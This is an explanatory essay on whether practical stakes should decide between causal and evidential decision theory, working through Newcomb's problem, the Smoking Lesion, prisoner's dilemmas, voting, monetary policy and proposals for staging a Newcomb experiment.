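# Should practical stakes decide which decision theory to follow?

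## Newcomb's problem and what "stakes" can mean

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what the agent believes and wants. The standard rule is to maximise expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adding up the results, and choosing the act with the highest total. Since the 1970s philosophers have disagreed about which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on the agent's doing it, so that whatever the act is evidence of counts too. In most choices the two theories agree, because most acts are evidence of a good outcome only by helping to cause it. They recommend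 different acts in Newcomb's problem and similar cases. Philosophers dispute which theory is right in these cases and whether the disagreement has any practical importance.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with a good record has already studied the player and forecast the choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left the box empty if the forecast was two-boxing. The player knows all this and cannot now change what the boxes hold. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, by Schmidtz and Wright, notes that Nozick's own version differed slightly. Both boxes were opaque,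 and the player had "enormous confidence" in the predictor, whereas Schmidtz and Wright specify a record of 90% correct.

| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column. Decision theorists call such an act dominant, and dominance looks like a conclusive reason to choose it. But Schmidtz and Wright draw the same game with different columns, one for a correct prediction and one for an incorrect one. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 if the prediction is correct and nothing if it is incorrect, while two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither act is dominant. With a 90% chance that the predictor is right, one-boxing looks far better.

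Dominance reasoning goes wrong in some ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is a waste of effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. He ignores that studying raises his chance of passing. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states, here passing and failing, do not depend on the act.

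In Newcomb's problem, "depend" can mean two things. The prediction depends on the choice as evidence, since anyone who learned that a player had taken one box would grow more confident that the box was full. It does not depend on the choice causally, because the predictor made the prediction before the player chose. Another of the encyclopedia's examples, a coin of unknown bias, shows the same distinction. Landing heads once is evidence that the coin will land heads next time, but the first toss does not affect the second.

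### The two calculations

Write R for the predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that the prediction matches the choice, whichever choice the player makes. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works the evidential sum with R at 0.9. EDT weights each outcome by its probability given the act:

- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

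A follower of EDT therefore takes one box, and thinks the choice an easy one.

CDT comes in several versions, which agree about this case. In the philosopher David Lewis's version the agent considers the various ways that outcomes might depend causally on the available acts, and gives each of these a probability that does not shift with the act under consideration. Here that amounts to a single number, p, for the chance that the million is already in the box:

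- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 ahead for every value of p, so the player need not even work out what p is.

The disagreement between CDT and EDT is narrow. A player who is sure of taking both boxes will put the chance of a full box at 0.1. Two-boxing is then worth $101,000 under both theories. They differ only on the value of one-boxing, which this player will not do. Under EDT it would be worth $900,000. Under CDT it would be worth $100,000, since the box is probably empty and leaving the $1,000 behind would not fill it.

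Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third view, functional decision theory (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory*. Under FDT, an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Followers of FDT take one box because a good predictor has in effect worked through their reasoning beforehand, but they disregard merely statistical correlations, such as one between a habit and a disease that share a bodily cause.

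A Newcomb case is any decision, with or without boxes, in which an act is evidence of a good outcome that it does not cause, so that CDT and EDT disagree.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

Popular tellings often make the predictor nearly infallible. The arithmetic asks for much less. Let k be the sure sum in the transparent box and M the prize in the opaque one. EDT values one-boxing at RM, and two-boxing at (1 − R)M + k, because the two-boxer gets k for certain and the prize only if the predictor has slipped. One-boxing is ahead when

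RM > (1 − R)M + k

which rearranges to

R > 1/2 + k/(2M).

With the original sums, the threshold is 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough to make the theories conflict. If the prize is only ten times the sure sum, the threshold is 0.55. The formula applies to dollar amounts only if every extra dollar is worth the same to the player. If the million is worth only a hundred times as much to the player as the thousand, the player should use that ratio, which gives a threshold of 0.505.

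Nozick thought near-certainty was crucial. In a passage that Neal quotes, he presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right with probability 0.6. By EDT that would be a mistake, since at 0.6 one-boxing is worth $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000. Neal believes that many people would take one box at those odds. Both men are guessing about what people would do, but by EDT's arithmetic a Newcomb case does not require a near-perfect predictor. If it did, hardly anything in real life could qualify.

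A predictor can be right 90% of the time without R being 0.9. Suppose that ninety players in every hundred take both boxes, and the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everybody. The predictor is right 90% of the time, but every opaque box is empty. The ten one-boxers get nothing, and EDT favours two-boxing just as CDT does. The philosopher Isaac Levi raised a difficulty of this kind in 1975, and the usual remedy is to stipulate that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers.

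The other catch concerns what players know about themselves. Neal argues that R is the right number to put in the sum only if nothing else the player knows changes the odds of a correct prediction, given the choice. At 90% accuracy, a player might suspect that he is unusual, one of the tenth whom the predictor misreads. At 99.99%, that is much harder to believe. So high accuracy matters after all, in that it makes it easier for a player to accept that the general figure applies to him.

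### What hangs on the choice

The stakes for a theory are the difference in expected value between the two acts, as that theory calculates it. When R is 0.9, the stakes are $900,000 − $101,000 = $799,000 for EDT and $1,000 for CDT. In general, they are (2R − 1)M − k for EDT and k for CDT, which implies the following.

| Accuracy (R) | Sure sum (k) | Prize (M) | By EDT, one-boxing is ahead by | By CDT, two-boxing is ahead by |
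|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5005 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 0.6 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $199,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.9 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $799,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.99 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $979,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.9 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $7,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.9 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

A better predictor or a bigger prize raises the stakes for EDT but doesn't change them for CDT, even if the predictor is perfect. Some philosophers think a perfect predictor settles the matter for one-boxing, because the player is then choosing between a million dollars and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the causal reply that the one-boxer does get the million but would still have done better by taking both boxes. The stakes for CDT depend only on the sure sum in the transparent box. Each dollar added to that sum raises the stakes for CDT by a dollar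 and lowers the stakes for EDT by a dollar. With a 0.9-accurate predictor and a million-dollar prize, the stakes are equal for the two theories when the transparent box holds $400,000.

So there is no neutral way to say how much is at stake in Newcomb's problem. If EDT is right, two-boxing loses $799,000 in expectation, whereas if CDT is right, one-boxing loses $1,000. Anyone who says that a fortune depends on the decision is therefore already assuming EDT.

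The money that players take home is not a neutral measure of the stakes. At 0.9 accuracy, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. The difference is the same $799,000 that EDT assigns to the choice, and a causal theorist can accept both averages while denying that the choice causes the difference. Picking a figure between EDT's and CDT's doesn't help either, because it requires weights for the two theories, and it is hard to see where those weights could come from except an opinion about which theory is right.

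### Three questions about practice

People who ask whether the dispute "matters" tend to run together three questions that have separate answers.

The disagreement matters in practice in proportion to how often Newcomb cases arise and how much people lose by choosing wrongly in them. The literature is divided on how often they arise. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT whom Neal quotes, holds that the situation with the boxes "never has faced and never will face any real person". Spencer, in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection of that name, suggests that realistic cases might arise in monetary policy, first-past-the-post elections and prisoner's dilemmas.

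The cost factor in the product has the problem just described. Suppose a thousand people each face the original problem once, with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. If they all take both boxes, they forgo $799 million between them according to EDT. If they all take one, they forgo $1 million according to CDT. The two theories give the same total, zero, only if the cases never occur.

The familiar complaint that two-boxers end up poorer raises the question of whether worse results are evidence against a theory. The answer does not depend on how common Newcomb cases are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that decision theory should address all possible decision problems, realistic or not. On that view, an imaginary example can count against a theory just as a real one can. Someone could also believe that Newcomb cases are common and still think two-boxing is correct in every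 one.

Ahmed and Neal show that whether Newcomb's problem could really occur is a separate question from how many boxes to take. Ahmed thinks the boxes are science fiction but defends the theory that favours taking one. Neal thinks an experimenter with enough money and few scruples could stage the problem with present-day methods, using a good but imperfect predictor, and he argues that participants should take both boxes.

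Evidence against CDT would make a person less confident in it. Large stakes, if they matter at all, could lead someone who is unsure which theory is right to take one box while still thinking CDT more likely. They would do so because the $799,000 gain the other theory calculates for taking one box is much larger than the $1,000 gain CDT calculates for taking both. Whether this is sensible or confused depends on whether the two amounts can be compared, and neither theory settles that.

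Well over half of the professional philosophers in PhilPapers' 2020 poll sided with neither one-boxing nor two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. *Survey Results* reports that, of the 1,071 respondents who answered the question, 39.03% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.81% gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to say. Two-boxers were therefore about 23% of all 1,785 respondents, and one-boxers about 19%.

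## Do the theories disagree in ordinary life?

CDT and EDT agree in normal circumstances, and Horwich (1985) concluded from this in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar choices cannot show which theory is right. He still rejected CDT on other grounds, including its complexity and its implication that in some situations every available act would be irrational. But a reader could easily take the agreement as a reason not to care which theory is right. If the two theories agree about pensions, careers and medical treatment, a person could adopt either and live much the same life.

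In the abstract of a talk called *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, Briggs argues that the puzzle cases are rare and that people can often handle them by changing how they describe the problem. A description of a decision includes the available acts, the possible states, and the agent's probabilities and values. A mistake in any of these can produce a false conflict between the theories. For example, someone who seems to face a prisoner's dilemma may care what happens to the other prisoner. In that case, her payoffs were wrong, and once she corrects them, cooperating may be rational under both theories.

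José Luis Bermúdez goes further. As Spencer reports, he argues that an ideal agent could never face a Newcomb case. His challenge to anyone with a real-life example is to show that it meets all of these conditions:

- One act has the better result in every state.
- The other act, in its favourable state, still beats the dominant act in its unfavourable state.
- The act has no causal influence on which state obtains.
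- The act is nonetheless evidence about which state obtains.
- EDT and CDT therefore give conflicting advice.

Bermúdez thinks that no proposed case passes. They usually fail because the evidence tends to disappear once the agent takes account of what she already knows about herself. By contrast, Robert Grafstein, another contributor to the collection that Spencer reviewed, seems to believe that the world is full of Newcomb cases, and *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, holds that most problems people face in real life are of this type. The disagreement is too wide to settle in general terms, so it helps to go through the proposed cases.

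### The Smoking Lesion

Suppose that smoking did not cause cancer, but that some hidden condition caused both. The statistician R. A. Fisher took a similar hypothesis seriously in the 1950s, and philosophers turned it into the best-known attempt at a Newcomb case without a predictor.

In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Of people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. The agent cannot observe whether she has it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, EDT values her options like this:

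- Refraining: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Smoking: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

The stakes are $979,000 for EDT and $1,000 for CDT, the same as with a 99% accurate predictor. EDT would also favour refraining if the correlation were much weaker, provided smoking raised the probability of having the lesion by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

Opinion divides over Newcomb's problem, but almost everyone agrees that refraining would be silly here, because it cannot remove a lesion. So the case looks like a realistic counterexample to EDT. The standard answer, which Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, endorses, is the tickle defence. It tries to show that EDT recommends smoking after all. Schwarz (2021), in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, sets out the reasoning:

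1. The lesion must produce smoking somehow, and the most plausible way is by producing a strong desire to smoke (the "tickle").
2. The agent can tell whether she has this desire.
3. If she has it, she can already infer that she probably has the lesion. If she lacks it, she can infer that she probably doesn't.
4. Whether she then smokes tells her nothing more about the lesion, so EDT advises her to smoke.

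Suppose that 90% of people who feel the urge to smoke have the lesion, both among those who give in and among those who resist. An agent who feels the urge then has an 89.2% chance of cancer whether or not she smokes. Under EDT, smoking is worth $109,000 and refraining $108,000, the same $1,000 difference as under CDT.

Bas van Fraassen objected that the lesion might act later, by affecting whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that the agent is then choosing only whether to try to smoke. Since trying is no evidence of the lesion, he argues, EDT tells her to try. Schwarz accepts this reply, which shows how redescribing the options can remove a conflict between the theories.

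The assumption about self-knowledge is harder to defend. Ahmed, citing Horwich, suggests that an agent who did not know her own beliefs and desires could not apply a decision theory. Bermúdez similarly thinks that a Newcomb case must be a dilemma for the person in it, so she has to know her own probabilities and values to see both recommendations. Schwarz answers that a decision theory requires only that an agent choose the best act by the beliefs and desires she actually has, which she could do reliably while knowing nothing about them. Hidden desires are also hard to dismiss as unrealistic, since many popular psychological theories include them. Schwarz seems right, since Bermúdez's demand suits an agent who works out expected values on paper, and few people choose that way.

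Ahmed's fallback is that deliberating would itself reveal the desire. As the agent grows confident that she will smoke, she learns what that implies about her. Schwarz points out that if she is only fairly confident, smoking would still be bad news. If she is certain, she has already made up her mind, and EDT can no longer put a value on refraining.

Ahmed also offers a proof by contradiction. Suppose that EDT recommends refraining, and that the agent knows both that smoking is worse news than refraining and that, if she refrains, it will be for that reason. Then refraining shows only that she is inclined to follow EDT, which has nothing to do with the lesion. So smoking isn't worse news, which contradicts the assumption. Schwarz tests this proof with a more detailed story, in which a gene causes cancer and, separately, a desire to smoke so strong that its carriers would rather smoke and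 get cancer than do neither. People without the gene have at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent lacks the gene but doesn't know it. Since every carrier smokes, refraining would be excellent evidence that she is healthy, so EDT recommends refraining, while CDT recommends smoking. Ahmed's proof doesn't apply because the agent doesn't know whether smoking is bad news. If she had the gene, she would prefer to smoke even if it meant getting cancer. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the scenario is coherent, though it seems to be.

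Yudkowsky and Soares have a different objection to the case, which concerns the source of the correlation between smoking and the lesion. If the agent lives among followers of EDT, none of them smokes, with or without the lesion, so smoking cannot be a sign of it. To keep the correlation, she must live among people who decide differently from her and not know that they do. They call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it.

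So a medical case divides the theories only for an agent who doesn't know her own desires and thinks her choice will reveal them. There may be such people, but their situation is far from common. The tickle defence can also prove too much, since Yudkowsky and Soares note that the same device yields a version of EDT that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer who relies on self-knowledge in the medical case needs to explain why it doesn't make the choice of boxes equally uninformative. One possible explanation is that a good predictor detects the player's reasoning as well as her urges.

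### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the prisoners' dilemma, which philosophers had been discussing for years, is a realistic Newcomb case. In the usual story, two prisoners must separately decide whether to inform on each other. In Lewis's version, each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves his $1,000. Neither can affect what the other does.

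| | Partner leaves the $1,000 | Partner takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| You leave the $1,000 | You $1,000,000, partner $1,000,000 | You $0, partner $1,001,000 |
| You take the $1,000 | You $1,001,000, partner $0 | You $1,000, partner $1,000 |

Your own winnings are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with your partner in the predictor's place. Lewis turns one problem into the other by removing details that he considers inessential. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on a process whose outcome could have supported one, such as making a replica of the player and watching what it does. The replica can be a poor one, because the theories conflict even when the predictor is barely better than chance. Another person in the same position is the most readily available replica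 of this kind.

How alike do the two prisoners have to be? Let a be the probability that your partner takes the money given that you do, and b the probability that your partner leaves it given that you do. The formula for Newcomb's problem carries over, with the average of a and b in place of R. If k is again the sure sum and M the prize, EDT tells you to leave the money when

(a + b)/2 > 1/2 + k/(2M).

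With Lewis's sums the threshold is again 0.5005, but the partner need not be equally predictable in both directions. The condition can also be written as a + b − 1 > k/M, which here means that your partner must be more likely to leave the money if you leave it than if you take it, by more than a tenth of a percentage point. This can hold even if your partner will almost certainly take the money. If the probability that your partner leaves it is 3% when you leave it and 2% when you take it, EDT values leaving the money at $30,000 and taking it at $21,000. CDT always values taking it at $1,000 more than leaving it. Lewis would take it however alike the prisoners were, just as he would take both boxes.

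Lewis used the argument against people who refuse to have intuitions about "goofball cases so unlike the decision problems of real life". He replied that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". But not every prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb case where the two theories disagree. Lewis notes in a footnote to the same paper that both theories recommend taking the money if your partner is too unlike you, if you both tend to choose at random, or if the sure sum is large relative to the prize.

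With the thousand-to-one payoffs, the theories conflict very easily. Suppose instead that two fishing crews each gain $40,000 by exceeding their own quota and lose $100,000 if the other crew exceeds its quota. EDT then recommends restraint only if one crew's restraint raises the probability of the other's by more than 40 percentage points. Two crews that share a skipper's training and a harbour might be that alike, but most pairs of strangers surely aren't.

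The tickle defence also threatens some of these cases. If two prisoners resemble each other only in how greedy they feel, a prisoner who has noticed her own greed already knows what it suggests about her partner, and taking the money gives her no further evidence. But if they resemble each other in how they reason about what to do, she may have to reach a decision to learn what it suggests. Ahmed thinks a person could realistically believe that her choice is evidence of another's even after she has taken account of what she knows about herself. He cites what psychologists call the "false consensus effect", people's tendency to treat their own preferences as a sign of what others prefer, and argues that this need not be irrational. The belief is enough for his purposes, because both theories work from what the agent believes.

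Several philosophers dispute Lewis's claim that a prisoner's dilemma is a pair of Newcomb problems. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, maintains that this is true of only some prisoner's dilemmas. Woodward, in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, rejects the claim outright. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, discusses the objection that Lewis overlooked differences in what the agents know. Bermúdez holds that in a true prisoner's dilemma each player's choice is independent of the other's, so adding a resemblance between the players turns the game into a different sort of decision. He may be right about how game theorists use the term, but this makes little difference to the practical question, because CDT and EDT still give conflicting advice to a person who thinks her partner will probably choose as she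 does.

### Voting

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an election with ten voters. Each can spend $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if all ten vote. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if all ten know that everyone in the group follows CDT, nobody will vote unless they are convinced from the start that the others will. Ten followers of FDT would all vote, since each realises that the others are reasoning in the same way, and each would end up with $999,000.

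CDT recommends voting in more cases than this suggests. Let q be the probability that the other nine all vote. CDT holds q fixed, so it values voting at q × $1,000,000 − $1,000 and abstaining at $0. It therefore recommends voting whenever q is above 0.001, even if the agent doubts that the others will vote. If the nine decide independently and are equally likely to vote, q passes 0.001 once each has about a 46% chance of voting.

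Unlike two-boxing, abstaining is not dominant here, because the tenth vote causes the payout when the other nine vote. The theories conflict only if the agent puts q below 0.001 and also thinks that her own voting would be evidence of a probability above 0.001. If she is sure that all ten will choose alike and expects them to stay at home, the stakes are $999,000 for EDT and about $1,000 for CDT. A group can certainly end up with such expectations, but a follower of CDT would also vote if she put q even slightly above 0.001.

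Large elections are closer to Newcomb's problem. Ahmed suggests that an ordinary voter is in a Newcomb case if voting is a nuisance, so that staying at home is better for her whatever others do; if she is practically certain that her vote will not decide the result; and if she takes her own vote as a sign of how others will vote. The last condition might explain why so many people vote anyway. Neal also compares voting and the prisoner's dilemma to an impersonal Newcomb problem.

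Ahmed cites Canada's 1992 referendum, in which students who planned to vote Yes expected a higher Yes share than students who planned to vote No. Bermúdez replies that the students may have planned to vote Yes because they expected Yes to do well and wanted to join in. He also doubts that staying at home is dominant, since people vote out of loyalty and obligation as well as for the result. Both points seem fair. The students' plans and forecasts would be correlated whichever came first. A committed supporter's own enthusiasm may also have given her, well before polling day, most of the evidence about fellow supporters that her vote could provide.

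### Monetary policy

The economic example comes from John Broome, who published it in 1989. A government must decide whether to expand the money supply. The public is good at predicting what governments do and has already formed an expectation about this decision.

| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds steady | No change | Recession |
| Government expands | Employment rises | Inflation |

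If the government prefers inflation to a recession, expanding gives the better result in both columns, so CDT recommends expanding. But if the government expands, its decision was probably predicted, in which case it will get inflation. If it holds steady, it will probably get no change, which it prefers to inflation, so EDT recommends holding steady.

The stakes are jobs and prices, and the required accuracy depends on how the government values them. If the four results are evenly spaced in value, with recession at the bottom and higher employment at the top, the sure gain from expanding is half the gain from being expected to hold steady. By the formula for Newcomb's problem, the public must then predict correctly more than 75% of the time before EDT favours restraint. Forecasters may be that accurate, but the threshold is far higher than the 50.05% in the standard Newcomb's problem.

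Bermúdez thinks that a tickle defence works here too. The public bases its forecast on economic data, ministers' speeches and the government's record, all of which the government can also see. Once the government has used them to estimate what people expect, its own decision should add little evidence, and EDT will then recommend expansion, as CDT does. The decision remains significant evidence of what people expect only if the public has noticed something about the government that the government has missed. Ahmed also rejects the economic cases. This year's policy may still affect next year's expectations, but a follower of CDT will take that into account as well, because it is an ordinary causal effect.

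### Predestination

Michael Resnik's textbook *Choices* (1987) gives an older example. Some Calvinists believe that God has already decided who will be saved. If a believer also thinks that a virtuous life is a sign of salvation but doesn't cause it, and she would enjoy a life of sin more, she faces a Newcomb problem. Under CDT she should sin, and under EDT she should be good. The stakes under CDT are a lifetime's forbidden pleasures, while under EDT they are salvation, which she presumably values so highly that even a very weak correlation between virtue and salvation would be enough to favor virtue.

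Depending on her theology, her conduct may or may not still be evidence of God's favour once she knows her own inclinations. If God's favour appears in pious inclinations, she can look for those and then do as she likes. If it appears in what a person does over a whole life, her conduct remains evidence even after she knows her inclinations. A sincere believer might also want to be virtuous out of gratitude or duty, in which case sin isn't the dominant option and both theories recommend virtue.

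Schwarz is inclined to agree with Resnik that believers in predestination effectively face a real-life Newcomb problem. He notes that Ahmed mentions the case early in his book but leaves it out of the chapter on realistic examples. The case deserves more attention, because an agent who believes there is a predictor faces a Newcomb problem even if the predictor isn't real, and belief in predestination has been widespread.

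### If the cases are rare

Ahmed concludes that versions of the prisoner's dilemma are the only realistic Newcomb cases. In these, as Schwarz observes, EDT recommends cooperating and CDT recommends defecting, and neither answer is obviously wrong. They therefore cannot show that EDT gives plainly bad advice about real life, as the Smoking Lesion was supposed to. On this view, how much the dispute matters in practice depends on how often people face dilemmas with lopsided payoffs and partners they believe to be like themselves. That is an empirical question, and philosophers have mostly argued about it from examples.

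Even if the theories almost never disagree in ordinary life, imaginary cases could still count against one of them. Schwarz says that EDT is in trouble if it gives clearly bad advice in even one scenario that we can coherently imagine. Horwich's observation about normal circumstances also supports looking at strange cases, because if the theories agree about familiar choices, anyone who wants to test them against particular choices has to use unfamiliar ones.

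A scenario does have to be coherent to count against a theory. Huw Price argued in 1992 that Newcomb's problem is incoherent, because someone who thinks the contents of the box depend evidentially on her choice must also think they depend on it causally. If he is right, the standard case fails as a counterexample because it is impossible, not because it is rare.

People who complain about goofball cases have a point about intuition. Nobody has much practice with reliable predictors, so a strong feeling about whether to take one box or two may be weak evidence. This is a reason to rely less on such feelings and more on arguments such as dominance, which do not depend on familiarity with the case. If the theories disagree only in a few prisoner's dilemmas, most people can also safely leave the dispute unresolved, though this does not make either theory more likely to be true.

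## Could a Newcomb problem be built?

Even if Newcomb cases seldom arise naturally, somebody might set one up on purpose. With the usual sums, CDT and EDT disagree as soon as the predictor is right slightly more than half the time, so the predictor doesn't seem to need supernatural powers. Neal presents his paper as an answer to Bermúdez, who had asked for a single fully described case that meets all the conditions. A case that a laboratory could stage would be hard to dismiss as science fiction. It would also show what sort of predictor people might really meet, and the choice between one box and two may look different if the predictor is, for example, a statistician using a questionnaire.

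### What the builder has to get right

The predictor has to beat the accuracy threshold, preferably by the same margin for one-boxers and two-boxers. The prediction also has to be final before the participant begins to deliberate. Otherwise, deciding to take one box might help to fill it, and CDT would recommend one-boxing. Neal therefore sends each participant through an examination room first. After the predictor fills the boxes, the participant enters a second room to decide, with pencil and paper and plenty of time. She plays only once, so she has no reason to build a reputation.

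The hardest requirement is that the predictor must remain accurate given everything the participant knows about herself, including how her deliberation is going. Neal illustrates the difficulty with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, who favour one-boxing. Cassandra, a game-show oracle who is right 99% of the time, asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She says yes, takes both boxes, and finds the opaque box empty. But she knew what Cassandra had asked and that philosophy students tend to take both boxes, so she could have worked out before choosing that the opaque box was empty. EDT would therefore also have recommended taking both boxes.

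Coin-tossing causes similar trouble. Suppose half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half do so with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart will be right 80% of the time. But a participant who has chosen the 0.8 strategy can infer that the million is in the box, whichever way her coin lands. Nozick dealt with this by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal finds the stipulation unmotivated, though he thinks participants in the standard problem would rarely have a reason to toss a coin.

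A person only has to believe in the predictor to face a Newcomb problem, so a builder whose only goal is to put somebody in one could use a fake predictor and a convincing story.

### Convincing the participant

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to build a Newcomb problem in 1992. According to Neal, their 40 participants first answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas. Shafir and Tversky then told them that a program recently developed at MIT had analysed the pattern of their answers and predicted their next choice. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or nothing. The researchers also told them that 92% of those who chose only Box B had found the 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both boxes. Of the participants, 65% took only Box B.

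On those figures, EDT values one box at 230 points and both boxes at 62.5. The stakes were 167.5 points for EDT and 20 for CDT. Neal estimates they were worth only about a dollar, and the session took about 40 minutes. He doubts that participants thought hard about the choice or had much reason to question the advertised accuracy, which was a lie because no such program existed.

Ahmed has a different doubt. He suspects that the participants thought the program had detected whatever caused their initial inclinations. In that case the tickle defence would apply, since they could feel those inclinations themselves. EDT would have recommended taking both boxes, as CDT does, and the experiment would not have been a genuine Newcomb problem. Neal accepts the inference but sees little reason to think the participants believed this about the program. The 65% figure doesn't settle the matter, because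 someone might give up 20 points just to see whether the program had predicted her choice correctly.

A real program might have done something similar. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. They chose the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse on new ones. Still, with prizes of 20 and 250 points, the theories conflict at any accuracy above 54%.

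In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz suggests a design that may be better. An experimenter tells a participant that she has just swallowed a pill that stops her from forming memories for the next few minutes. A transparent box holds $10, an opaque box holds $1,000 or nothing, and whatever she takes goes to her favourite charity. The experimenter says that she faced the same choice yesterday, also on the pill, and that he has put in the $1,000 only if she left the $10 behind that time. She has already watched him correctly predict other people's choices, sometimes the same person's on many successive days. Those people could be paid actors. Schwarz thinks that, under suitable circumstances, many participants would give the experimenter's story a probability above 0.8.

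EDT requires far less confidence than that. With $10 against $1,000, it favours taking one box if the probability of the $1,000 is more than one percentage point higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. One weakness of the design is that a participant who has seen others come back day after day may suspect that today's choice will decide what goes into tomorrow's box. If she thinks the chance of this is above 1%, and cares about the charity's income tomorrow as much as today, CDT also favours taking one box, because that might cause a $1,000 donation. The experimenter would have to convince her that this was the last round.

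Slezak (2013), in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, proposed an "easily realizable experiment". As Neal describes it, the experiment would use recordings of the brain's electrical activity, which can reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it, and a machine could fill or empty the box during that gap. Neal objects that less than half a second is a ridiculously short time to deliberate. The timing also matters because, if the participant has done all her thinking before the machine reads her brain, that thinking helps to cause the prediction, and CDT would approve of her settling on one box beforehand. Slezak offered the experiment in support of the view of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who late in life compared Newcomb problems to Escher's impossible staircase, and not to show that the standard problem is coherent.

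### Predicting from categories

Neal's own predictor sorts people into categories. Groups differ on average in almost everything, including fondness for popcorn and skill at backgammon, so it would be a coincidence if they all took one box equally often. One category might be people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. These traits don't have to influence the choice. Height, for example, might help the predictor only because it correlates with sex.

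Suppose that 80% of the population are in a category where 5% would take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% would. The obvious method, forecasting whatever most people in a category would do, correctly identifies 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To make the two rates equal, the predictor has to randomise. If it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and a random 13.9% of the larger one, it correctly identifies 77.0% of one-boxers and the same share of two-boxers.

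The accuracies below are the best that Neal obtains in three examples. The stakes follow from the formula for the standard sums.

| Share of population in each category | Share of each category taking one box | Best equal accuracy | Stakes for EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 5%, 55% | 0.770 | $539,000 |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 80%, 10%, 70% | 0.707 | $413,000 |
| 10%, 90% | 40%, 0% | 0.941 | $881,000 |

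In the last example, the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 94% of the small category, even though most of its members take both boxes. The shares in all three examples are assumptions chosen to show how the method works, and real groups might differ by less.

Neal proposes that the builder find the real shares by deceiving people, since answers to hypothetical questions are unreliable. The builder tells a sample of people that they face a predictor of some stated accuracy, perhaps bribes others to vouch for it, and watches what they choose. If the results would not support the claimed accuracy, he tries a lower figure on new people, until the claim matches the accuracy he can achieve. He can then tell later participants the truth. Possibly no figure above the threshold would ever match, because people might become less predictable each time the builder lowered the claim. Neal thinks this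 unlikely, and that seems right, given how little accuracy the conflict requires.

A second practical problem is the number of categories. Twenty yes-or-no traits produce more than a million, too many to sample one by one. The builder could instead fit a statistical model that estimates each person's chance of one-boxing from their traits, then group people into a few bands by that estimate.

### What participants may know

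If a participant knows her category and how the predictor treats it, her choice gives her no evidence about what is in the box. If the predictor always forecasts two-boxing for her category, for example, she should expect an empty box whatever she does. If she doesn't know her category, she should use the predictor's overall accuracy to judge what is in the box. She could plausibly not know her category if it depends on brain volume or gene variants, but not if it depends on age or height.

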